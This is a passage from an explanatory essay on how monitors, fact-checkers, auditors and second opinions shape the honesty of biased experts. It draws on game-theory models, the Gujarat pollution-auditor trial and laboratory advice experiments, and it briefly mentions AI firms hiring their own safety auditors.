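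The fund brokers with opposite biases of 12 points cannot both gain from the same lie, since any departure from the right share that helps one hurts the other. With squared losses, the right share also minimises their combined loss, so neither could profitably pay the other to go along with a lie. If the second broker wanted the client to invest only 4 points too little, their combined loss would be smallest when the client invested 4 points too much. The first broker could then profitably pay the second to let a small exaggeration pass.

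## What does a monitor do to an expert who wants to look competent?

The experts in the previous sections cared about what the decision-maker would do, and none had a reputation at stake. Many real experts care at least as much about what people think of them, because a consultant wants more work and a civil servant wants promotion. Economists call this motive career concerns. In models of reputational cheap talk, the expert's payoff is their reputation, defined as the probability observers assign to the expert being competent after comparing the advice with whatever has come to light.

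A monitor reveals something about the expert as well as the question, and this can be enough to make advice honest without a fine. Suppose half of all experts are strong and always find the right answer, while the rest are weak and find it 55% of the time. If the truth always comes out, any mistake shows that the expert is weak. Weak experts then do best to report whatever they found, since it is more likely to be right than wrong. Real advisers seem to feel a similar pressure. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, reported in *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, concern about losing future business reduced bias.

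But the truth often stays hidden, and the advice can determine whether it comes out. If an expert advises against drilling and the company follows the advice, nobody learns whether there was oil.

### When cancelling a project hides the expert's mistakes

Liu and Sanyal (2012), in *When second opinions hurt*, study a government that asks an expert about a reform and can cancel it later if the early news is bad. In a numerical version of their model, the reform is equally likely to succeed or fail. Starting it costs 0.6, which the government cannot recover. Success then brings in 1, and failure costs another 0.75. The experts are the same mix of strong and weak, and each knows which kind they are. If the government doesn't start the reform, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded.

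With no early news, strong experts tell the truth, but weak ones report only 59% of their favourable findings. If an expert recommends the reform, success raises their reputation from 50% to 75%, and failure reduces it to zero, because a strong expert would never have recommended a reform that failed. At a 55% chance of success, recommending it leaves a weak expert with an average reputation of 42%. Advising against it also leaves the expert at 42%, because weak experts do so more often than strong ones. Weak experts' reluctance to recommend the reform helps the government, since a reform with a 55% chance of success isn't worth starting.

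Now suppose the government gets a progress report partway through. A reform that will fail always gets a bad report, and one that will succeed gets a good report 85% of the time. After a bad report, the government cancels the reform and avoids the possible loss of 0.75, but then nobody learns whether the expert was right. If weak experts behaved as before, a cancellation would reduce an expert's reputation only to 32%, because the report might be mistaken. Recommending the reform would then give a weak expert an average reputation of 52%, compared with 42% for advising against it. Weak experts therefore recommend the reform more often, until doing so becomes less impressive.

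| Successful reforms that get a good report | Favourable findings that weak experts pass on | Government's payoff if experts do not adapt | Government's payoff once they adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| no report | 59% | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 85% | 82% | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| 95% | 71% | 0.076 | 0.074 |

The 85% report has almost no direct effect because it is barely accurate enough to act on, but the experts' response to it reduces the government's payoff by about a sixth. Each extra recommendation leads the government to spend 0.6 on a reform that has only a 47% chance of both succeeding and getting a good report. Improving an existing report from 80% to 85% can also hurt the government, which would have ignored the 80% report and lost nothing.

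The harm disappears when the report is about 87% accurate, but a slightly less accurate report can do more damage. At 81%, the government ignores the report if it expects weak experts to hold back and acts on it if it expects them to recommend freely. Either expectation can prove correct. If the government expects weak experts to recommend freely and they do, the payoff falls to 0.020.

Liu and Sanyal show that early news does harm when weak experts know little and the news is barely good enough to act on. If weak experts in this example were right at least 77% of the time, their favourable findings would justify starting the reform. The government would then want to hear more of these findings, and any report clearly worth acting on would help.

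The government would like to promise to ignore the 85% report, but the experts wouldn't believe it, because cancelling after a bad report would be slightly better than continuing. The government can instead hand the decision to someone who loses nothing if the reform fails. That person never cancels, so mistakes come to light, weak experts become cautious again, and the government's payoff returns to 0.043. Liu and Sanyal give the example of a minister with a pet project, who might leave the decision to cabinet colleagues with less to lose. When weak experts are well informed, the best delegate may be someone who fears failure more than the government does and so will act on news the government would ignore.

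### When it helps to hide a failure

Caution is not always useful. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) considers a firm whose adviser recommends either a risky project or a safe course. Outsiders see when a project fails, but not when the adviser keeps quiet about a good one. The adviser shares the firm's preferences over projects and doesn't know their own ability.

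In the paper's numerical example, a project is worth recommending if it has at least a 50% chance of success. If advisers followed that rule, a success would raise an adviser's reputation from 50% to 56%, and a failure would lower it to 40%. An adviser who recommended a borderline project would therefore expect a reputation of 48%, compared with 50% for giving safe advice. Observers cannot see that the project was borderline, so they judge it like the average recommended project, which has a 62.5% chance of success. This makes a failure look worse than it should. Advisers respond by recommending only projects with at least a 52.5% chance of success.

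The cheapest way for the firm to make advisers bolder is to pay them when a project they recommended fails. A bonus for success would go mostly to advisers with strong projects, who would have recommended them anyway. Borderline projects fail more often, so a payment for failure is more likely to go to the advisers who need encouragement, and in the example it costs 39% less. The firm still never removes all the excess caution, because the last projects it would gain only break even and it would have to pay advisers to recommend them.

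A monitor can have some of the same effect. Suppose an internal reviewer vetoes some of the bad projects before launch. If the veto is public, it damages the adviser's reputation as much as a failure would, so the career motive for caution stays the same. If the veto is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer blocked a risky project or the adviser recommended the safe option, so the adviser has less to fear from recommending a risky project.

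Cancellation hurt Liu and Sanyal's government by giving weak experts this kind of cover, whereas the firm benefits because the recommendations it gains are worth having. In the example, at the firm's preferred level of caution, a confidential review that catches about 5% of bad projects replaces the payment entirely. A stronger review makes the adviser too bold.

### Watching results and watching decisions

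Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes seeing the results of an expert's decision from seeing the decision itself. His main example can be told with fund managers who bet on whether a market will rise or fall, when both are equally likely. Half the managers are able. They always recognise a coming rise, but when the market is about to fall, they can only guess its direction. The other half always guess. The managers don't know which kind they are.

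If investors see only whether a bet succeeded, managers protect their reputations by trying to be right. They follow their own signals, and 62.5% of their bets succeed.

If investors also see the bets, this honest behaviour breaks down. Investors who expected it would draw these conclusions:

| | Market rises | Market falls |
|---|---|---|
| Manager bet on a rise | 67% likely to be able | 50% likely to be able |
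| Manager bet on a fall | 0% likely to be able | 50% likely to be able |

Betting on a rise never makes a manager look worse than betting on a fall, and sometimes makes the manager look much better, so even a manager who expects a fall bets on a rise. The best remaining outcome is that every manager makes the same bet. Only half the bets then succeed, which Prat calls a failure of discipline. Investors also learn nothing about which managers are able, which Prat calls a failure of sorting.

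Watching decisions isn't always harmful. If able managers also recognised at least three out of four falls, they would still bet honestly while investors watched, and seeing the bets would help investors choose between managers. Watching does harm when one decision is much better evidence of ability than the other. In those cases investors would also learn the most from an honest manager's bets, so they would find it hard to keep a promise not to look.

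Prat also finds that monitoring decisions and monitoring results complement each other. Only the fear of being proved wrong stops managers from making whichever bet looks clever. When results come to light more reliably, investors can watch decisions more openly without causing conformity. This is a reason to keep deliberations private until the results are known. Prat notes that even Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it.

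The evidence from real funds is only suggestive. Prat cites a 1992 paper in which Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that American pension funds had lower returns on shares than mutual funds did. Pension fund managers explain their strategies to professional overseers, while mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. The pension funds' lower returns fit the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

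### When an honest adviser avoids the suspicious answer

Some experts worry more about looking biased than about looking incompetent. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) shows that this worry can lead an adviser to mislead a client even when both want the same thing. One of his examples is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. Saying so would make a policymaker more likely to think the social scientist is racist, and so to discount their advice on other questions.

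The model also fits a financial adviser. Suppose the client thinks that half of advisers are honest and that the rest always recommend a risky fund. The fund is equally likely to be good or bad, and honest advisers judge it correctly 75% of the time. The client later sees how the fund did and then consults the same adviser about another investment.

If honest advisers report what they find, recommending the fund damages an adviser's reputation even when the fund does well. Biased advisers recommend every good fund, while honest ones recommend only three quarters of them, so the probability that the adviser is honest falls from 50% to 43%. If the fund does badly, the probability falls to 20%. An adviser who advises against the fund looks certain to be honest, however the fund performs.

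An honest adviser who thinks the fund is good must therefore choose between helping the client now and protecting their own influence over the next decision. If the client's loss is the square of the error, as in the earlier examples, and both decisions matter equally, lying now does about 12 times as much harm as losing reputation would do later. The adviser therefore tells the truth unless the next decision matters at least about 12 times as much as this one.

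Morris shows that when the future matters enough, the first round of advice conveys nothing. If honest advisers start to avoid recommending the fund, a recommendation looks even more suspicious. Biased advisers then have less reason to recommend it too, and the client learns nothing from either kind of adviser. The damage is therefore greatest when the current decision matters least. When it matters more, judging advisers by their records helps the client, who learns whom to trust and may get some honest advice from biased advisers with reputations to protect.

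A monitor that reveals how the fund performed does not remove the honest adviser's problem, because biased advisers recommend good funds too. Performance would be enough only if honest advisers never made mistakes, since one wrong recommendation would then prove bias. If honest advisers do make mistakes, the monitor would have to establish what the adviser knew at the time. Morris's client would therefore benefit from seeing the evidence behind the advice, whereas Prat's investors can do better by not seeing what the manager decided.

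### When reputation makes a monitor more valuable

An expert's concern for reputation makes monitoring more valuable when the monitor makes the expert's mistakes more likely to be discovered. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2025), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, show how much this can matter when two experts compete by answering the same question at the same time. Able experts are always right and care only about their own reputations. Less able experts are right somewhat more than half the time and care about how they compare with their rival.

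Suppose observers think that one expert, the favourite, is 95% likely to be able and a rival is 50% likely, and that less able experts are right 60% of the time. If the truth stays hidden, observers can only compare the two answers. When both experts report honestly and agree, the rival's reputation rises to 62%. When they disagree, it falls to 5%, while the favourite's falls only to 90%. Disagreement widens the favourite's lead, so a favourite who is secretly less able wants to disagree. The rival has probably found the same answer, so the favourite's best chance of disagreeing is to report the opposite of their own finding.

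A less able expert who starts with the better reputation, and whose payoff is their share of the two experts' combined reputation, contradicts every finding when the truth comes out less than about 22% of the time. Above about 23%, the same expert is completely honest, because being proved wrong would destroy their reputation. A small increase in monitoring can therefore make this expert honest, but an increase that stays below about 22% has no effect on their honesty. If the experts start with equal reputations, or care only about their own, they are honest however rarely the truth comes out.

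A decision-maker who knows something about the subject can also act as the monitor. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who has to choose between an expert who knows the answer and a quack who knows nothing. Each wants the judge to choose them. The answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the judge has a rough estimate of it.

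If the estimate is never off by more than 0.5, the judge can reject any claim more than 0.5 away from it. When both claims pass this test, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert. If the judge then chose at random, the quack would make only moderate claims, because they pass most often. The judge can prevent this by favouring the more extreme claim, which doesn't make the judge less accurate when both speakers are equally credible. The quack then does equally well with any claim, so the quack can spread claims over the whole range, as the true answers are. The expert does best by telling the truth, which always passes the test.

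In this equilibrium, the judge picks the expert 79% of the time. Halving the largest possible error in the judge's estimate to 0.25 raises this to 89%. The quack behaves the same way when the judge is better informed, so the whole improvement is a direct effect.

Hörner and Onuchic contrast this with earlier work by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen, in which experts are rewarded by the listener's opinion of them and slant their advice towards what the listener already believes. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, experts are rewarded for being chosen, so the judge can treat two equally credible speakers differently. The model's main application is to human raters who choose between two chatbot answers, only one of which draws on the relevant facts.

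The expert stays honest even when the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the quack knows some of what the expert knows, or the judge starts out favouring one speaker. In these cases the quack may make safer claims, especially if the judge already favours the quack. This honest equilibrium is the best one for the judge, but there are others, including babbling. Honesty also depends on how the judge chooses between two plausible claims, and a real judge may well prefer the one that sounds less surprising.

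## Whose side should the monitor be on, and who should pay for it?

A fact-checking organisation chooses which claims to check, pays for the work and may care who wins the argument. *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking* (Levkun, 2022) treats this monitor as a third player with its own aims and costs.

### Why a partisan may check more than a friend

The expert in Levkun's model is like the share broker without commitment, who can call a share "good" or "bad" or say nothing. The monitor announces in advance how often it will check each claim. A check costs c and fails with probability f. If it succeeds, everyone learns whether the claim is true. The monitor cannot falsify a result, so its aims affect only how often it checks each claim. It may want the client to decide well, the sale to go through, or the sale to fail.

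Suppose the client gains $100 by buying a good share and loses $100 by buying a bad one, the broker earns $200 per sale, and one check in four fails. As before, 12 of 36 shares are good, so without a monitor the client buys nothing.

Now suppose the monitor checks every claim of "good". The broker calls all 12 good shares and 12 of the bad ones "good", and says nothing about the rest. The checks confirm nine good shares, which the client buys, and expose nine bad ones. They fail for the other six, three of which are good, so the client is indifferent about these and refuses them. If the broker lied less often, an unverified "good" would probably be true and the client would buy, but then the broker would want to lie about every bad share. An imperfect monitor therefore doesn't stop the lying.

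The 24 checks lead to nine sales, which are worth $900 to the client and $1,800 to the broker. A monitor that values only the client's gain will pay up to $37.50 per check, and one that values only the broker's fees will pay up to $75. In general, when the client would otherwise refuse, the limit is

t(1 − f) × the monitor's gain from the sale of a good share,

where t is the client's acceptance threshold. Below this price the monitor checks every claim of "good", and above it the monitor checks nothing. There is no middle course, because checking half as many claims halves both the cost and the benefit.

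A monitor that wants the sale to fail never checks here, since the client already refuses everything. That changes if 24 of the 36 shares are good. The client then buys unless warned, and the broker calls every share "good". Thirty-six checks expose nine of the 12 bad shares, which saves the client $900 and costs the broker $1,800. The highest price at which each monitor checks is:

| The monitor favours | 12 of 36 shares are good | 24 of 36 shares are good |
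|---|---|---|
| the client | $37.50 | $25 |
| the broker | $75 | never checks |
| the broker's opponents | never checks | $50 |

If a check costs $45, a monitor loyal to the client is useless in both cases, while the right partisan is worth $900 to the client. The partisan is willing to pay more because the broker's fee is larger than the client's gain. If the fee were $50, the broker's friend would stop checking when a check cost $18.75, well below the loyal monitor's limit. Levkun accepts that the ranking depends on how strongly each monitor cares, so a loyal monitor with a more generous budget would do as well. But a client who can't provide that budget might do well to have one partisan on each side. If a check costs less than $50, one of the two will do it, whichever way the client leans.

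Levkun also assumes that when several equilibria are possible, the monitor gets the one it prefers. In the first case, the broker earns nothing from a bad share whatever they say about it, so they could call all 24 bad shares "good". The monitor would then need 36 checks to produce the same nine sales, and the loyal monitor's limit would drop to $25. In the second case, the broker could stay silent about every share. The client would still buy them all, and the monitor would have no claims to check.

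A check that never fails is much more valuable. The broker can't sell a bad share by lying about it and may as well stay silent, so the monitor has to check only the 12 true claims. The loyal monitor would then pay up to $100 for each check.

### Why two monitors may check less than one

Suppose 12 of the 36 shares are good, a check costs $30, and the client has two loyal monitors. Either monitor alone would verify 75% of claims, and the client would buy nine good shares. But when there are two, each would rather let the other pay, and Levkun finds three equilibria. In two of them, one monitor does all the checking and the other does none. In the third, each verifies any given claim with only 20% probability, which leaves the other just willing to pay $30 for a check. Together they verify 36% of claims, and the client buys about four good shares.

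The second monitor helps when checks cost less than about $9.40. Both monitors then check every claim, and together they verify 94% of them. Levkun cites a 2018 study by Chloe Lim, who found that the Washington Post's fact-checker and PolitiFact had both checked only about one statement in ten. Free-riding may be part of the reason, though the two organisations might also prefer not to repeat each other's work. Partisans on opposite sides would not free-ride like this, because only one of them ever wants a given claim checked.

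### Monitors who want to catch liars

Some monitors favour neither side and only want to find lies. *Why Us and not Them?* (Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, 2025) studies such a fact-checker, who can check only one of two rival politicians. A politician with no true fact to report may invent one, and suffers some shame if the fact-checker exposes the lie.

A neutral fact-checker that wants to catch lies must end up finding the same share of false claims on both sides. If one politician lied more, the fact-checker would always check that one, who would then stop lying and no longer be worth checking. Voters would do best if the fact-checker watched the politician who more often lacks a true fact, just closely enough to stop that politician from inventing one. A fact-checker that wants to catch lies won't do this, because there would be none to catch. The tax collector in Border and Sobel's model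 had the same problem and solved it by committing in advance to a checking policy. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois show that a bias against the politician who should be watched can also solve it.

They also looked at PolitiFact's ratings from January 2009 to January 2013, which covered about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats. PolitiFact rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones "half true" or worse. In the model, a neutral lie-hunter could not produce this gap. A fact-checker who strongly favoured Democrats could, but so could one with a mild preference for catching Democrats, because Democrats would then be more careful. The gap alone therefore doesn't show which way a fact-checker leans.

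### Paying people to argue one side

Levkun's partisans already have their own motives, but in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) a decision-maker creates partisans by paying for them. Gathering evidence takes effort that the decision-maker cannot see, and pay can depend only on the final decision.

In a simple version of their model, a company can expand, shrink or stay as it is. There may be evidence for expanding and evidence for shrinking. Looking for each kind costs $100 and succeeds 40% of the time. The company changes course if it gets evidence on one side only. If it gets evidence on both sides or neither, it stays as it is.

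Suppose the company asks one impartial investigator to look for evidence on both sides and pays a bonus if it changes course. A bonus for not changing course would reward an investigator who did nothing. Searching one side gives the investigator a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching the other side as well raises this only to 48%, because the new evidence may cancel out the old. The bonus therefore has to be at least $1,250 to make the second search worthwhile, so the company pays at least $600 on average for $200 of work. An investigator who found evidence on both sides could also earn the bonus by hiding the evidence against changing course.

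The company can instead hire two advocates and pay a bonus to one if the company expands and to the other if it shrinks. Each advocate wins 24% of the time if they search and never if they don't, so a bonus of $417 is enough to make both search, and the company pays $200 on average for the same work. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would persuade one investigator working alone to search on both sides.

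An advocate will hide evidence that hurts their own cause, but the other advocate has a strong incentive to find it. The case for advocates is weaker if the company can pay a single investigator for each piece of evidence found. Even so, *Partisan Advocates*, whose model allows such contracts, finds that people who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones.

### A go-between who leans the other way

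Advocates give the decision-maker more evidence. *Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) shows that a biased intermediary can help even without any evidence. The mediator hears the expert's advice privately and then tells the decision-maker whatever the mediator likes.

Suppose a fund broker wants the client to invest 25 percentage points too much. This bias makes direct advice worthless, so the client's expected loss is 0.083. If the broker instead speaks only to a mediator, who wants the client to invest about 17 points too little, the advice can become useful. In one equilibrium, the broker says "low" if the right share to invest is below 17% and "high" otherwise. The mediator always passes on "low", but changes "high" to "low" one time in ten. The client invests 25% after hearing "low" and 58% after hearing "high".

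The mediator's occasional distortion gives the broker a reason to report honestly. If "low" always meant a right share below 17%, the client would respond by investing only 8%. Brokers who found a share between 8% and 17% would then do better to say "high". "Low" would now mean a share below 8%, so the client would invest even less. More brokers would switch, until none said "low". Because the mediator sometimes reports a high share as "low", the client invests 25% after "low", and every broker who finds a share below 17% prefers that to the 58% the client invests after "high".

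The mediator's bias makes the distortion credible. A mediator who hears "high" expects the right share to be 58%, but wants the client to invest about 42%. That is halfway between 25% and 58%, so the mediator is willing to choose at random. A neutral mediator would pass on every "high" unchanged, and the advice would be worthless again.

The client's loss falls to 0.0625, although the mediator knows nothing about the fund and destroys some of what the broker reveals. The whole gain comes from the broker revealing more to the mediator than the broker would tell the client directly. Ivanov proves that for any expert's bias, some biased mediator does as well for the decision-maker as the best possible neutral device, such as a machine programmed to garble messages at the right rate.

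*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* applies the idea to a senior official who stands between a junior expert and a minister. *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction* finds that even a mediator who leans the same way as the expert can improve communication. In practice, it would be hard to find a mediator with just the right bias, and a client who misjudged that bias would misread the advice.

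### Overseers who are afraid to disagree

Reputation gives a neutral monitor another reason to do too little. In Fox and Van Weelden's *Partisanship and the Effectiveness of Oversight* (2008), an executive proposes a reform and an overseer can veto it. Both care far more about whether the public thinks they are competent than about the reform.

Suppose the public gains 1 from a needed reform and loses 2 from a mistaken one. The executive has a 60% chance of being competent, and the overseer has a 50% chance. Competent people always judge a reform correctly, while the others guess. Half of overseers feel confident in their own ability and half don't, and 70% of each group are right about themselves.

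Out of 200 proposals, confident overseers privately disagree with 29. Of these, 17 are mistaken and 12 are needed, so vetoing all 29 would leave the public 22 better off. Unconfident overseers disagree with 41, of which only 13 are mistaken, so vetoing those would leave the public 2 worse off. The best rule is therefore that only confident overseers veto the proposals they disagree with.

A neutral overseer never vetoes. The executive is right 80% of the time, so an overseer who disagrees is probably wrong. Even if the public knew that only confident overseers used the veto, using it would lower an overseer's reputation from 50% to 48%.

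The same veto would reduce the executive's reputation from 65% to 31%, so an overseer from a rival party, who gains when the executive looks bad, will use it. In this example, the overseer will do so if they care at least roughly 6% as much about hurting the executive's reputation as about protecting their own. Overseers who care much more than that about hurting the executive also veto some proposals when they aren't confident, but the public loses little from those vetoes here.

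Even a neutral overseer would veto when confident if they put just 3% as much weight on the reform as on their own reputation. A rival's motive disappears if the public always learns whether the reform was needed before it judges the two politicians, because a veto then reveals nothing more about the executive. Fox and Van Weelden also find that neutral overseers veto too much when they know their own ability well, since the less able ones then veto to appear confident. In that case, the public is better off with an overseer from the executive's own party.

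In this model the executive simply proposes what seems best. *Ex Post Review and Expert Policymaking* (Patty and Turner, 2021) examines how the expert responds when the overseer has different policy goals. It finds that in some situations the prospect of review leads the expert to make bad choices on purpose, and review makes the expert less accountable to the overseer. The overseer may then do better to give up the power to review. Turner's *Reviewing Procedure versus Judging Substance* finds that an agency can make full use of its expertise if the overseer reviews only how much effort went into a policy, not the policy itself.

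### Which bias helps

In each of these models except Patty and Turner's, a neutral monitor can be worse than a biased one because it has too little reason to take steps such as paying for a check, looking for evidence that may cancel out what it has already found, or contradicting someone with a better reputation.

The models differ on which bias helps, largely because their monitors have different powers. Levkun's monitor and Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates can withhold evidence but not fake it. The decision-maker needs somebody to look for that evidence, and a partisan on either side may do so. Ivanov's mediator can say anything, so its bias has to match the expert's quite precisely. Fox and Van Weelden's overseer has a veto, and the best overseer may be a rival if neutral overseers use the veto too little, or an ally if they use it too much.

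A partisan monitor who could falsify the results of a check would be just another biased expert, so the case for partisan monitors is much stronger when someone else can verify their findings.

### When the monitored party hires the monitor

A client can pay for the checks, but when many people rely on the same advice, each would prefer that the others paid. The party being inspected often ends up hiring the inspector, who then has a reason to please it.

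In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

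The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
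- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ran back-checks at some of the other plants, without telling the auditors or the regulator. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, but the back-checks found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

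The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't their customer, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from more honest auditors.

The plants also changed their behaviour. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the reductions. This change probably depended on the regulator's willingness to act. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

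The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work best together. Back-checks alone would be weak if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. With only random assignment, auditors could still take a bribe, or skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them. There is also some non-experimental evidence that tying pay to accuracy helped in the second year.

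The same conflict of interest appears in finance. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Six technology companies now face a similar question about who should audit their safety controls, though not their advice. Under a voluntary agreement with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the trial. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. The companies will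 also choose their auditors before they settle what the auditors should look for, because the deadline for control standards is in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Gujarat's remedy may be hard to copy in full for AI. The state had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the trial, and any of them could measure boiler smoke. Far fewer organisations can audit a leading AI company, so assigning them at random would probably achieve less. Payment from a common fund and unannounced repeat audits by a different team need fewer auditors.

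## What do people do when they know their advice will be checked?

In the models, experts calculate what each lie would earn them and change their advice as soon as monitoring makes different advice more profitable. Real advisers may calculate less, and may be influenced by things that most of the models leave out, such as guilt. Researchers have tested how people respond to monitoring by paying them to give biased advice, and by following stock analysts, rating agencies and politicians whose work came under more or less scrutiny.

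### When the client has another adviser

In Sah and Loewenstein's first experiment, a client had to estimate how many of the 900 dots on a grid were filled in. The right answer was 301, but the client saw only nine of the dots. A biased adviser who knew the answer sent the client a figure. The client earned a $5 voucher for an answer within 10 dots of the truth. The adviser earned $5 if the client's answer was too high, and $10 if it was too high by at least 100.

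Some clients also heard from a second adviser, who earned $5 if the client got the answer right. This adviser could study the whole grid but didn't know the answer. Clients knew how each adviser earned money. About half of the biased advisers who shared a client knew about the second adviser.

| | No second adviser | Second adviser, biased adviser unaware | Second adviser, biased adviser aware |
|---|---|---|---|
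| Biased advisers who exaggerated by 10 dots or more | 45.8% | 54.9% | 78.7% |
| Average exaggeration | 120 dots | 92 dots | 173 dots |
| Clients who answered correctly | 29.2% | 47.1% | 48.9% |

Advisers in the first two columns had the same information, so the differences between them are due to chance. Across both columns, 50.5% of advisers exaggerated, compared with 78.7% of those who knew about the second adviser. Even so, 48.0% of clients with two advisers answered correctly, compared with 29.2% of clients with one.

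This design is rare in separating the direct effect of adding a second adviser from the strategic effect of telling the biased adviser about it. Adding a second adviser without telling the biased one raised the share of correct answers by 18 percentage points. Telling the biased adviser raised it by only 2 more points. Clients gave the second adviser's figure about twice as much weight as the biased adviser's, which partly protected them. But with only about 50 clients in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point loss from telling the biased adviser.

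The results don't fit the simplest models. Those models predict that an expert who always wants a higher number will convey nothing through cheap talk, yet about half of the advisers who didn't know of a second adviser gave honest figures, and clients put some weight on them. A second adviser who never hears the first one's advice resembles the auditor who investigates the fund independently. That auditor didn't change the broker's incentives, but advisers here were less honest when they knew of a second adviser.

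### When the second opinion costs money

The second experiment had 268 biased advisers and 268 clients. Some clients had no second adviser, some had one for free, and some could buy a second opinion with a $2 bonus. With no second adviser, 53.8% of the biased advisers exaggerated. This rose to 63.2% when the client could buy a second opinion and 75.0% when the client was certain to get one. The average exaggeration rose from 112 dots to 173 and 183, so the possibility of a second opinion increased it nearly as much as the certainty of one.

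Of the clients who could buy a second opinion, 71% did. Buyers answered correctly 48.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those who declined and 21.5% for clients who had no second adviser. A right answer paid $5, so the improvement was worth about $1.40, less than the $2 price. Clients with the option earned $2.59 on average, including any bonus they kept, and clients with no second adviser earned $3.08. Those who declined earned almost as much as clients with no second adviser, so most of the gap came from buyers paying more for the second opinion than it was worth, which the clients in the models would not do.

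In the third experiment, every client could buy a second opinion, and the biased advisers knew how good it was and what it cost. The second adviser either knew the right answer or had looked at the grid for only ten seconds.

| Second adviser | Biased advisers who exaggerated | Average exaggeration | Clients who bought the opinion | Clients who answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer, costs $0.50 | 44.6% | 70 dots | 78.6% | 80.4% |
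| Knows the answer, costs $3 | 59.6% | 115 dots | 48.1% | 46.2% |
| Ten-second look, costs $0.50 | 66.7% | 142 dots | 52.9% | 15.7% |
| Ten-second look, costs $3 | 75.0% | 157 dots | 17.9% | 8.9% |

Better second opinions clearly made the biased advisers more honest, but the effect of price alone could be due to chance. When the second adviser was cheap and knew the answer, the biased advisers exaggerated by much less on average than the 112 to 120 dots of advisers working alone in the earlier experiments. This comparison is rough because it involves different groups of people, but it suggests that this kind of second opinion improves the first one.

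It is not obvious why the prospect of a check should make advisers exaggerate less. A client who buys the true answer can ignore the adviser's figure, so the figure matters only if the client doesn't buy, and then exaggerating benefits the adviser as much as before. Extreme figures also don't seem to have prompted clients to check, since those who bought a second opinion had received much the same advice as those who didn't. Sah and Loewenstein think the advisers feared the shame of exposure.

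Clients who never checked may have benefited from advisers' fear of being checked. Four of the 12 clients who turned down a cheap opinion from someone who knew the answer were right, compared with none of the 24 who turned down the cheap ten-second opinion. Deterrence would produce this pattern, but the numbers are tiny.

A poor second opinion may be worse than none. In the third experiment, clients who could get only a ten-second opinion were right 9% to 16% of the time, compared with 22% to 29% for clients with no second adviser in the earlier experiments. The ten-second advisers had no reason to exaggerate, but they guessed too high by an average of 32 dots in one group and 119 in the other. If the comparison holds, the strategic effect outweighed the direct one. But the third experiment had no group without a second adviser, and its clients were students, while those in the earlier experiments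 were university alumni.

### When the client might come back

Sah and Loewenstein's last experiment, with 632 biased advisers, made honesty more rewarding. The advisers saw the grid but didn't know the exact answer. They earned $5 if the client's estimate was right and $8 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The researchers told about half of them that there might be more rounds and that the client could switch advisers after each one.

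When there was only one round, a second adviser again made the advice worse, raising the average exaggeration from 46 dots to 70. When there might be more rounds, the average was 37 dots without a second adviser and 31 with one. The prospect of repeat business more than halved exaggeration when clients had a second opinion, but had no clear effect on advisers working alone. The evidence that the effect of repeat business depends on having a second adviser is modest (p = 0.07), but it fits models of career concerns, in which reputation keeps experts honest only if their mistakes are likely to be discovered. A client with only one adviser is less likely to discover mistakes because they have little to compare the advice with.

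More honest advice did not lead to better decisions. Among clients with two advisers, 36.3% answered correctly when there might be more rounds and 46.8% when there was only one round, though the difference may be due to chance. As in the first experiment, simply having an unbiased opinion helped clients.

### Do second advisers give the first one an excuse?

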